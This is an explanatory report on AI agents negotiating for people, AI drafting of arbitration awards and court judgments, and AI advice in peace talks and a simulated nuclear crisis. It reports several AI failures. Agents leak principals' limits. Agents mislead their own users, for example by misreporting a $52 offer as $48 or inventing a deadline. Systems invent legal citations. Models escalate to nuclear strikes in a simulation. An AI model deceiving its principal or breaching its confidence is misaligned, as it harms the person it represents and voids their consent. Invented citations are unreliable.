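The 17 publicly downloadable language models in the test revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models managed this in 6% to 75% of cases, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one duty. In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and some mistakes came from agents accepting terms that only the old limit allowed. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which probably hurt their scores. Liu tried better instructions and an automatic software check on one model, and neither helped much.

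A spending limit can affect how an agent negotiates even if the agent never exceeds it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) benchmarked agents on consumer purchases, giving buyer agents budgets from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the list price. With the largest budgets, some agents paid more than the list price, often because they had told the seller their budget when asked. Average discounts were also nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, because agents with plenty to spend accepted offers sooner. A user who sets a generous limit just in case may therefore pay more.

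### What a stronger agent is worth

The office market in Project Deal shows what happens when one person's agent is better than another's. Each of the 69 employees who volunteered had $100 to spend. Their agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's most powerful model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45. The average price in the market was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the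 seller and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer. The average price differences are based only on completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding good opportunities.

The employees seemed not to notice the difference. On a scale from one to seven, where four means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split (p = .35), but a real preference could also go undetected in a sample this small. Some sellers may have cared more about getting rid of an item than about its price. Outside an experiment, someone whose agent sold a broken bike for $38 would have no reason to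 suspect that $65 had been possible.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models and much more expensive goods. They compared deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest negotiators, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one received 7% to 14% less. The goods included property, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so even a 2% difference is nearly $30,000. In both studies, however, the agents traded in markets with a visible asking or list price, and neither study shows how well they bargained in absolute terms.

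### Measuring agents against a theoretical ideal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared agents with the best play that theory allows. They ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate over a quantity and a single payment:

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

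seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40). If demand is high and follows a bell curve, a buyer who orders 80 units can expect to sell about 76 of them, for a total of $4,560. Making the 80 units costs $2,400. Any payment between $2,400 and $4,560 leaves both sides with a profit, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $2,160 difference. The seller has reason to doubt what the buyer says about demand, because the buyer has a reason to pretend it is low.

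In theory, ideal play in such a game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy, given its beliefs, and each side updates its beliefs correctly from the other's offers. In equilibrium, the two sides reach a deal after 1.25 rounds on average. The AI agents took 2.98 rounds, but they reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible joint profit. A few extra rounds between machines take seconds, so the delay may matter little unless a person has to approve each offer.

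The agents divided the profit more evenly than theory predicts. In equilibrium, the side that loses less by waiting gets more. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer should have received about 13% of the profit but got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have received about 91% but got 71%. A patient principal may therefore get less through an AI delegate than through a perfect negotiator.

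The weakest models made the worst errors. In 19.2% of negotiations, they accepted a deal that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such deals. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest. Nearly all the bad deals involved two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. A simple calculation before signing would catch these errors, but breaches of confidence like those in Liu's test are harder to check automatically, because a leaked limit does not show up in the final terms.

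Liang and Xu's results also complicate the lesson of Project Deal, which compared only Anthropic's models. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one won a larger share, whether it was buying or selling. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each agent affected the division more than the strength of the model did. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. Patience was probably the stronger instruction because it was a number that both agents knew and could calculate with.

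### What a remedy for unequal agents must solve

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and brokers. That could happen even if some agents are better than others, since a mediocre negotiator may be better than none. But the gap between better and worse agents is hard to police, because people who lose out may not know it, so a remedy that relies on complaints would miss most cases.

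Giving everyone the same agent does not guarantee an even split. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer took 91% of the profit. With two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the buyer took 38%. If a landlord and a tenant both used the same model, it could favor one of them without either having chosen that. Certifying that agents negotiate well, to guarantee everyone a decent baseline, would have a similar weakness, since the same model can do well against one opponent and badly against another. Any useful test would have to pair agents with the opponents they will actually meet, in both roles, and be repeated when the models change.

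### Whether a person should check each move

Another way to protect principals is to let them review their agent's moves. *Choose Your Agent*, published in February 2026, tested what they lose by doing so. Its 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others accepted or declined. Every group played three games, with access to an AI adviser in one, a coach in another and a delegate in the third, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on each turn whether to use the AI and could not see whether the others were using it.

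The researchers scored each group by the share of the maximum possible gain it achieved. Groups of humans without AI averaged 0.537 in an earlier study.

| | Change in group score from the earlier study | Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted offer | Joint gain per accepted trade, manual offer | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 15% |
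| Delegate | +0.084 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 19% |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI. Only the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains, and the evidence for this is suggestive at best (p = .033, or .10 after correcting for three comparisons). The result also relies on a comparison with people who played at a different time.

*Choose Your Agent* attributes the delegate's advantage to the removal of a "human filter", since the delegate's offers went straight to the other players. The AI tended to propose larger trades, while people liked small, even swaps such as one chip for one chip. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of those who heard from the coach changed their offer.

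The table only partly supports this explanation. AI-assisted offers led to about as many accepted trades in adviser games as in delegate games (158 and 160), and those trades were almost as good. The larger difference is in the offers that people made by hand. Perhaps the delegate's bold offers improved everyone's opportunities. The researchers also concede that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in delegate games. And the AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players with an adviser or a coach little time to think.

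If the finding that people earn more by letting the agent act holds up, it is a good welfare argument for delegation. The benefits might also spread to people who don't delegate, since players who made all their own offers in delegate games did at least as well as those who used the delegate. But the finding is uncomfortable for anyone who wants people to stay in control, because it makes human review look like a waste of money.

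However, the game does not test the main reason for review, which is that a person can add preferences they had not stated. Players knew exactly what each chip was worth, so they had no such preferences to add. In a real purchase, the principal could mention at the last moment that they already own the snowboard. Equal swaps may also build trust that helps later, which a single game with strangers cannot measure.

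In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations. One agent either worked alone from a written description or could consult a user, played by another AI model, who had to approve the final deal. Consulting the user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user spoke only at the start, and it disappeared when the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

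Differences in the games and players may explain why these results seem to conflict. The user's involvement helped most in games about splitting a fixed sum or haggling over a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It made no significant difference in the two games that more closely resemble the chip game, where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently. A firm user may help an agent win a bigger share without helping it find a better deal for everyone. A simulated user is also unlikely to share human players' preference for even swaps.

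Pan and colleagues also found that agents were about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side when a user was present. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, or by inventing a deadline. Another AI model identified these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a user who approves a deal based on a false report has not meaningfully agreed to it.

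*Choose Your Agent* suggests a compromise, a "veto window", in which the agent's deal takes effect after a set time unless the principal objects. The window gives no real control to a principal who never checks the deals, and checking every one takes up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. It would work better if it showed the other side's offer instead of the agent's summary. The agents in Project Deal had no such check, and Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

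### Speaking for people who are absent

Agents can also represent people in discussions about public questions. On Habermolt, the public platform described in *Habermolt*, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It regularly checks the open discussions, joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks the statements proposed by other agents. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, then picks a winner. Discussions have no rounds. When a new statement arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider their rankings, and recalculates the winner.

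The researchers tested only indirectly how faithfully the agents represented people, by measuring how similar the opinions in a discussion were. If agents reported their users' own views, the opinions should vary about as much as the users do. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means practically identical in meaning, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar. Part of the gap between the two averages may come from the users, since only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and people who sit through one may have more unusual views. But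 the agents may well have been filling in what language models typically write about a subject.

The winning statements seemed to fit the agents well. Two AI judges compared them with a summary written by a single model, and preferred the winning statements in 62% and 93% of clear verdicts. However, the judges relied on the agents' notes and opinions, so if an agent had misunderstood its user, the error would have carried over into the verdict. The winning statements were also vague, and the judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily a policymaker could act on them.

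Users can correct everything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the notes changes only what the agent writes afterwards, so a user whose agent has joined 50 discussions would have to find and fix the old mistakes one by one.

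## AI in binding arbitration and court decisions

The loser of an arbitration usually has to accept the award, even if it contains mistakes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that has administered disputes since 1926, now has an AI system that writes the first draft of such awards.

### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

The system opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool for generating awards that a major arbitral institution had put into use. It was still limited to construction in the spring of 2026, but by early December it also took commercial cases, again with two parties and documents only. Both sides have to opt in; otherwise, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration.

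The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the web page for the service, sets out the procedure:

1. Each side submits a statement of its position, its evidence and the legal authorities it relies on.
2. The AI extracts the claims and summarises the exhibits and the law. Each side checks the summary of its own submissions and can correct it.
3. The AI writes up the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues. The parties can comment, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
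4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries, and then analyses each issue. The arbitrator gives feedback on the analyses.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it as needed and issues it.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can check its account of their case but not its reasoning. In a dispute like the one over the builder's last $20,000, the homeowner could check that the AI had recorded the leaking gutter, but not how much weight the AI gave it or whether the arbitrator changed the result. Human arbitrators also keep their drafts secret, but they write those drafts themselves.

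The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI arbitrator on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Past awards are a sensible source because they contain arbitrators' reasons as well as their results. However, a model trained on them also learns whatever habits those arbitrators shared, good or bad, and it is unclear how well what it learns from construction cases applies to other commercial contracts.

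The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has described the AI's job in two different ways. Before the launch, it announced in *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) that the AI would "evaluate the merits of claims" and prepare draft awards. On its current page, the AAA calls the AI mainly an analytical and summarising tool and promises "100% Human Judgment". Both descriptions can be true of the same case if the AI assesses who should win and the human arbitrator feels free to disagree.

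The only performance figures are the AAA's own. It advertises cost savings of 35 to 45% and resolution 20 to 25% faster, and attributes figures of about this size to "early results" in construction cases. Alongside these figures, it does not publish the number of cases or what it compared them with. The number may be small, since *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026. The opt-in rule probably slows uptake, because a party that expects to owe money has little reason to agree to a faster decision.

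The AAA's page gives no accuracy rate, and it is unclear what such a rate would measure. Two competent arbitrators can disagree about the same file, so a mismatch between the AI and one human doesn't show which was wrong. A better test would give the same files to several arbitrators, some with the AI's draft and some without, and compare how often the arbitrators within each group agreed. It would also help to know how often human arbitrators reverse the draft's result. If they almost never do, either the drafts are very good or the review is very light, and comparing the two groups could help show which.

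### An award that relied on invented cases

Parties who use the AAA's system know that an AI will draft the award, whereas the losing side in a Quebec arbitration inferred from the footnotes that an AI had drafted theirs. The Quebec Superior Court annulled that award on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

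Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about C$1.2 million for the beds that were empty in between. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. A national agreement then gave Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ did not file one until August 2024. The arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten, heard half a day of argument and dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was too late.

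ARIHQ and Osman gave the court two reasons to annul the award. The first was that it violated public policy. Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period, so a 90-day deadline looked illegal. The judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected this argument. A court may consider whether the result of an award offends fundamental principles, but it may not correct the arbitrator's reading of the law, even a law the parties cannot contract out of. Sheehan added that the 90-day rule was a requirement to give notice before bringing a claim, not a limit on the time for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar 120-day rule in a construction case.

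The second reason succeeded. The arbitrator had supported his reasoning with an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers given for the court decisions belonged to other cases. His award cited real authorities only where it summarised the parties' arguments. The health authority objected that no expert had established the use of AI. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result.

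The health authority also pointed out that Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. But the code does list failure to follow the agreed procedure, and Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. A minor breach would not justify annulment. The court has to weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings and the effect on the award. Here the invented cases were central, so a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

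False citations do not prove that the arbitrator delegated the decision. They show that he did not check his sources, but he might have made up his own mind after the hearing and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be terrible work, but the decision would still be his. The judgment contains a good reply to this objection, although Sheehan does not present it as one. He quotes the Court of Appeal's observation that decision-makers often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who gets the reasons from a machine skips that test, even if the first impression was his own.

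The annulment did not establish that the claim had been filed in time. On the public-policy point, Sheehan himself had cited real precedent that supported a result like the arbitrator's. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again for the same reason. Osman, which had first asked for its money in August 2021, faced another arbitration.

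### What an arbitrator may leave to an assistant

Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. They may rely on research assistants, clerks, help with translation and citations, and notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. He distinguished Canadian immigration cases in which officers had used Chinook, a program that displayed applicants' information in a convenient form, because the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions. He also accepted that an award might survive some erroneous references, or the use of AI as a drafting tool, for example if the AI played a minimal part or dealt with a less important issue.

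The judgment is unclear about whether an arbitrator may use AI to write a first draft. One passage requires the chosen arbitrator to draft the decision without delegating to third parties, which taken literally would rule out a draft by anyone else, but another treats AI drafting as potentially harmless.

In 2002, the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa considered whether an arbitrator had let his assistant, a trainee lawyer named Dario Milo, decide a case. *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* concerned the sale of a business for about 49 million rand. The parties had agreed that the arbitrator, a lawyer with about forty years' experience, would have an assistant, and later agreed to pay the assistant 300 rand an hour. Milo took notes at the hearing, did research, discussed the merits with the arbitrator and wrote the first draft of the award.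 After losing and seeing the two men's fee schedules, the sellers argued that Milo had really decided the case.

The court's test, which works equally well for software, is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". An arbitrator may use an assistant, preferably after agreeing with the parties on what the assistant will do, but the assistant must never take over the decision. This arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. He told Milo his views and the result he intended before the drafting began, disagreed with parts of the draft, and spent 15 hours considering, rewriting and discussing it. His fee schedule supported this account, and the sellers had no evidence against it.

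In the same judgment, the South African court found that the arbitrator had made a serious mistake about what the parties had conceded. Without that mistake, he would presumably not have let the buyer avoid paying 1.8 million rand in interest that it admitted it owed. The court still upheld the award, because an honest mistake is not misconduct. The Quebec court, by contrast, set aside an award whose result was defensible. Both outcomes depended on whether the arbitrator had done the thinking that the parties had hired him to do.

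By this standard, the AAA's procedure starts from a strong position, because both parties have agreed to an AI draft. The South African court held that using help the parties had expressly or impliedly accepted could not be a breach of duty. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's comment on the AAA system, warns that a party might still accuse the tribunal of exceeding its powers by using AI to help decide the case. A party that had opted in would find it difficult to sustain that accusation.

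But Milo's arbitrator formed his views before having them put into a draft, whereas the AAA's arbitrator receives the AI's analysis of each issue before the draft award and may read it before forming any view. As a precaution, an arbitrator could read the parties' documents and write down a provisional result before reading the analysis, but this would use some of the time the AI is supposed to save.

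### A court judgment with the same problem

Judges get their power from the law, so they can't justify using an AI draft by pointing to the parties' agreement. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), decided on 31 July, arose from a divorced couple's dispute over school fees. The father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer temporarily appointed as a judge) ordered that they stay at the private school, then made a second order keeping them there while the father tried to appeal.

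The judgment behind the second order contained about a dozen errors in its citations and quotations. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations combined passages from different cases. One case, cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. The father's lawyers found the errors, and a senior law librarian confirmed them. Both sides agreed that the mother's lawyers had not supplied the false references.

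All three appeal judges left the children in their school. Two thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, called AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that she would not have hesitated to hold that the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". She accepted AI for tasks such as research, summaries and help with drafting, if the judge verifies the output. She wanted a professional body to consider the acting judge's conduct, after giving the judge a chance to explain.

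Opperman wrote only for herself, and her remark about machines concerned a situation she had not found to exist, so it does not bind later courts. Her remedy is a more useful guide. She decided the case again by applying the real law to the facts, and reached the same result as the acting judge. An appeal court can do this, but a court reviewing an arbitral award usually cannot, so it must either leave a tainted award in force or send the parties back to begin again.

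The Supreme Court of India took a harder line in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), decided four weeks before *FJL v TGO*. It set aside a company-law tribunal's ruling that relied on invented precedents, along with the appeal decision that upheld it. In a passage that Opperman quotes, the court said that the smallest trace of AI-invented material in a judge's reasoning is enough to overturn the ruling, whether or not it affected the outcome. The court supports the use of AI in adjudication, with a human in the loop at every stage.

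The Indian rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out what the judge was thinking. It will sometimes force people to repeat a case over one bad footnote on a side issue. Sheehan's approach avoids that waste but requires a court to estimate how much an invented case mattered to someone who may never have read it.

### Sound reasoning and a passive signature

All of these AI cases began with false citations. Suppose instead that an AI writes a careful thirty-page analysis of the builder's bill that cites only real cases and is as good as most arbitrators would produce, and the arbitrator skims it for ten minutes and signs it.

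If the homeowner could prove this, the award should fail the South African test, because the arbitrator exercised no judgment of his own. Consent to the AAA's procedure would not necessarily make the award valid, because the parties agreed to an AI draft followed by a human decision and would have received only the draft. In Quebec, the delegation would presumably count as a breach of procedure, but the court would also weigh the breach's effect on the award. The homeowner would have trouble arguing that a closer reading would have changed a well-reasoned result. But Sheehan also gave weight to the parties' confidence in arbitration, so the case could go either way. India's rule against fabricated material would not apply to the award.

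*ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, an article on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, argues that using AI in drafting would not in itself have justified annulment if the Quebec arbitrator had verified his authorities independently. This is probably right as a prediction, but it sets a low standard, since checking that a case exists is clerical work that software can do. The South African test is much stricter, requiring the arbitrator to weigh the arguments and be capable of rejecting the draft. The article also insists that an award must reflect the arbitrator's own discretion, but an arbitrator could verify every citation without exercising any.

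The homeowner would also have to find the evidence. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, an article by the South African law firm where Milo is now a partner, explains why this is difficult in court cases. Judges deliberate in secret, account for their decisions through their published reasons and need not reveal what their clerks contributed. A litigant who suspects that AI was used must also overcome the presumption that judges keep their oath. Guidance for judges in England and Wales says they generally need not describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI. According to press reports cited in the article, a draft policy in South Africa would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool.

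Disclosure would help with honest judges and arbitrators, but less with one who wrote "AI assisted with drafting" and left out that he had barely read the result. Time records are better evidence. In the 2002 case, the fee schedules first raised suspicion against the arbitrator and then helped to clear him. A platform such as the AAA's could also record how long the arbitrator spent on the parties' documents and which conclusions in the draft he changed. But these records would be imperfect, because an arbitrator who thinks hard and agrees with a good draft leaves almost the same trail as one who keeps it open on the screen without reading it. Courts might also refuse to open such records, to protect the secrecy of deliberations.

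So far, people have detected that a decision was delegated to AI by finding invented cases in it. As AI systems get better at citing real cases, and as more arbitrators learn to check citations, this evidence will become rarer whether or not delegation does. The rule against delegating a decision could then remain in force but be enforced mostly against people who are careless about citations.

### An award with no human arbitrator

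The American Arbitration Association (AAA) does not let its AI decide cases alone. The closest thing it offers is the Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party to a construction dispute submits its material and receives a simulated decision based on the same reasoning the AI arbitrator uses. The result is informational and not binding, but it could influence who agrees to use the AI arbitrator. If the simulation predicts the eventual award well, a homeowner who loses in it will probably decline to opt in, or will settle.

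It is unclear whether courts would enforce an award made by AI alone, with no human review. The best argument for enforcement is consent. As the Wolters Kluwer article points out, Quebec's ground for annulment closely resembles one in the New York Convention. Both depend on whether the arbitration followed the agreed procedure. If two companies knowingly agreed to an AI arbitrator and got one, the arbitration followed their agreement. The ban on reviewing the merits would then protect the award from challenges over the AI's errors, just as it does for a human arbitrator's honest mistakes. This would support finality, but at the expense of any party that lost because of an error.

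In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) thinks that a court would set aside an award if the arbitrator had effectively handed the decision to an AI tool, but that parties can agree to a more substantive role for AI if they are properly informed. The 2002 ruling in his own case does not settle how far such an agreement can go. The judges said that arbitrators must perform their duties personally unless the parties agree otherwise, but also that an assistant may "in no circumstances" take over the decision. They had no reason in 2002 to consider an AI that the parties had appointed as the arbitrator, which would not be anyone's assistant.

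Some of the objections from the other cases are weaker here. Opperman's relies on a judge's oath and on the constitutional right to a court, which Milo notes does not apply to private arbitration. Sheehan's argument that parties are entitled to the decision-maker they chose would even support using the AI if they had chosen it. His concern about public confidence would remain, as would the question of whether a country's arbitration law allows a non-human arbitrator.

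Another article from the same firm, Webber Wentzel's *AI walks into an arbitration*, warns that a court could refuse enforcement even if both parties had consented, particularly if nobody can examine, trace or adequately explain the AI's reasoning. A language model can give readable reasons for a decision, but they may not be how it reached that decision. The same is true of human judges, but courts trust them, partly because they have taken an oath and can lose their jobs. A court that wanted more assurance from an AI could ask for the model version, the instructions it received and a rerun on the same documents. A different result on the rerun would weaken the winner's case for enforcement.

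If a court refused to treat the AI's decision as an award, the winner might still sue on the underlying contract, arguing that the loser had promised to accept the result. That would be slower, and the New York Convention would not help the winner collect abroad. Courts in one country might also accept an AI's award while courts in another refused it, and a losing company with assets in both could move them to the country that refused. These risks give arbitration bodies a practical reason to keep a human signature on every award, even if the human rarely changed the text.

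## AI advice in peace talks, emergencies and military crises

In peace talks and military crises, AI systems mostly advise, so they have less formal power than a system that drafts arbitration awards. But a missile strike launched on bad advice cannot be undone, while a court can sometimes annul a bad award.

Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries are exploring the use of AI to find patterns in intelligence that could give early warning of an attack, and to plan responses to different scenarios. Much of this work is secret. Peace processes are easier to examine because the United Nations publicises its consultations.

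### Consulting a thousand people at once

In 2020, the UN envoy for Yemen used an AI-powered online dialogue to ask hundreds of civil society representatives about a nationwide ceasefire and the peace process. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace mediation organisation, reports that by March 2026 the UN's political department had adapted Remesh, the commercial platform behind that dialogue, for more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan and Guatemala. A senior official can question up to 1,000 people in real time, in their own languages and dialects, and the software helps find where they agree.

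In January 2021, a committee of the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum, the UN's negotiating body for Libya, finished a four-day meeting in Geneva. Stephanie Williams, the acting UN envoy, then joined an AI-powered chat in which 1,000 Libyans answered questions about politics, security and the economy. Most of them were in Libya, across all its regions, and the rest were abroad. More than 70% agreed that the committee's results were positive, according to the UN mission's press release, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (UNSMIL, 2021).

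This gave Williams a quick indication of whether a result reached in Geneva had support in Libya, which a mediator otherwise has to guess from politicians who claim to represent the public. The 70% may be too high, because people who join an online chat with a UN envoy probably think better of the UN's efforts than those who stay away. The participants also had no power over what happened next. Software can speed up consultation, but Libya's leaders still have to agree to hold an election. The elections planned for December 2021 never took place, and the process was still fragile in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *Libya's political process regains momentum, but window for action is narrowing* (2026). By then the UN mission had also tried a slower format, in which about 120 Libyans spent six months producing almost 600 recommendations.

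*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to write joint statements during a war. Between April and July 2024, more than 100 peacebuilders took part in online dialogues run with the Alliance for Middle East Peace. They included Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. The organisers used language models and bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that people on both sides support. A simple version of this ranking scores each statement by its approval rate on the side that supports it less. A statement that 95% of Israelis and 40% of Palestinians approve would score 40 and rank below one that 70% of each approve.

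The process ended with a set of statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with. That level of agreement is impressive for mid-2024. But all the participants already worked for peace, so they were much easier to unite than two governments would be, and no government had to act on the demands. Konya works at Remesh, which has a commercial interest in the method.

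### Advice to one side of a negotiation

AI can also help one government draft terms that suit it better. In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a special representative of Vladimir Putin and head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, told an AI conference in Moscow that AI helps to prepare for negotiations. He said that one can ask an AI system what an agreement might look like, then ask how to make the text better reflect Russia's position and answer Russia's concerns with stronger arguments. His remarks appear most fully in a Russian news report, АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026).

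The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, in *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), reported Dmitriev's remarks as an account of how he works on draft peace agreements with Ukraine. The words both outlets quote do not mention Ukraine, and they describe what a person can ask an AI system rather than what Dmitriev has asked. 24 Kanal's reading is still plausible, since a meeting between Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe was being prepared that week. Dmitriev did not name the model.

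If he does use AI this way, it is an adviser to Russia, not a mediator. This is not improper, since diplomats have long used lawyers and speechwriters to improve their drafts, and Ukraine's negotiators can use AI in the same way. The risk for Russia is one-sided advice. An assistant asked only to make a text more favourable may never point out that the other side would refuse to sign it. The AI that flattered students in Bergen and Kraus's roommate experiment had a similar weakness. A negotiator could guard against this by also asking the system to criticise the draft from the other side's position.

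It is unclear how many diplomats work like this. In October and November 2026, the AI Negotiation Forum, which brings together practitioners and researchers, surveyed negotiators around the world about AI. It plans to discuss the results in January 2027.

### A nuclear crisis played by language models

Researchers use simulations to study what AI would advise in a nuclear crisis. In Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers. State Alpha had far more nuclear warheads, and State Beta had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released stronger models.

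A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal, which declared what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect at once, so neither side could wait to see what the other did.
5. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps further up. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

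The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical values.

| Value | Options | Range |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 concessions | From complete surrender to a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return to start line | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 non-nuclear steps | From a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
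| 125 to 350 | 4 nuclear warnings | From an announcement that weapons are "under consideration" to aiming at the enemy's forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 levels of nuclear use | From one tactical (battlefield) strike to several |
| 850 and 950 | 2 strategic threats | From a threat against major cities to a final warning |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | An attack on the capital and population centres |

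In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450, the level of tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one side reached 850, the level of a strategic threat. The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models chose to fire a weapon, because it appears to count every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, and it does not separate choices from accidents.

The models never used any of the eight concessions. Their mildest action was returning to the start line, which they did 45 times, in 6.9% of their choices. When a model became less aggressive, it reduced the violence without conceding anything.

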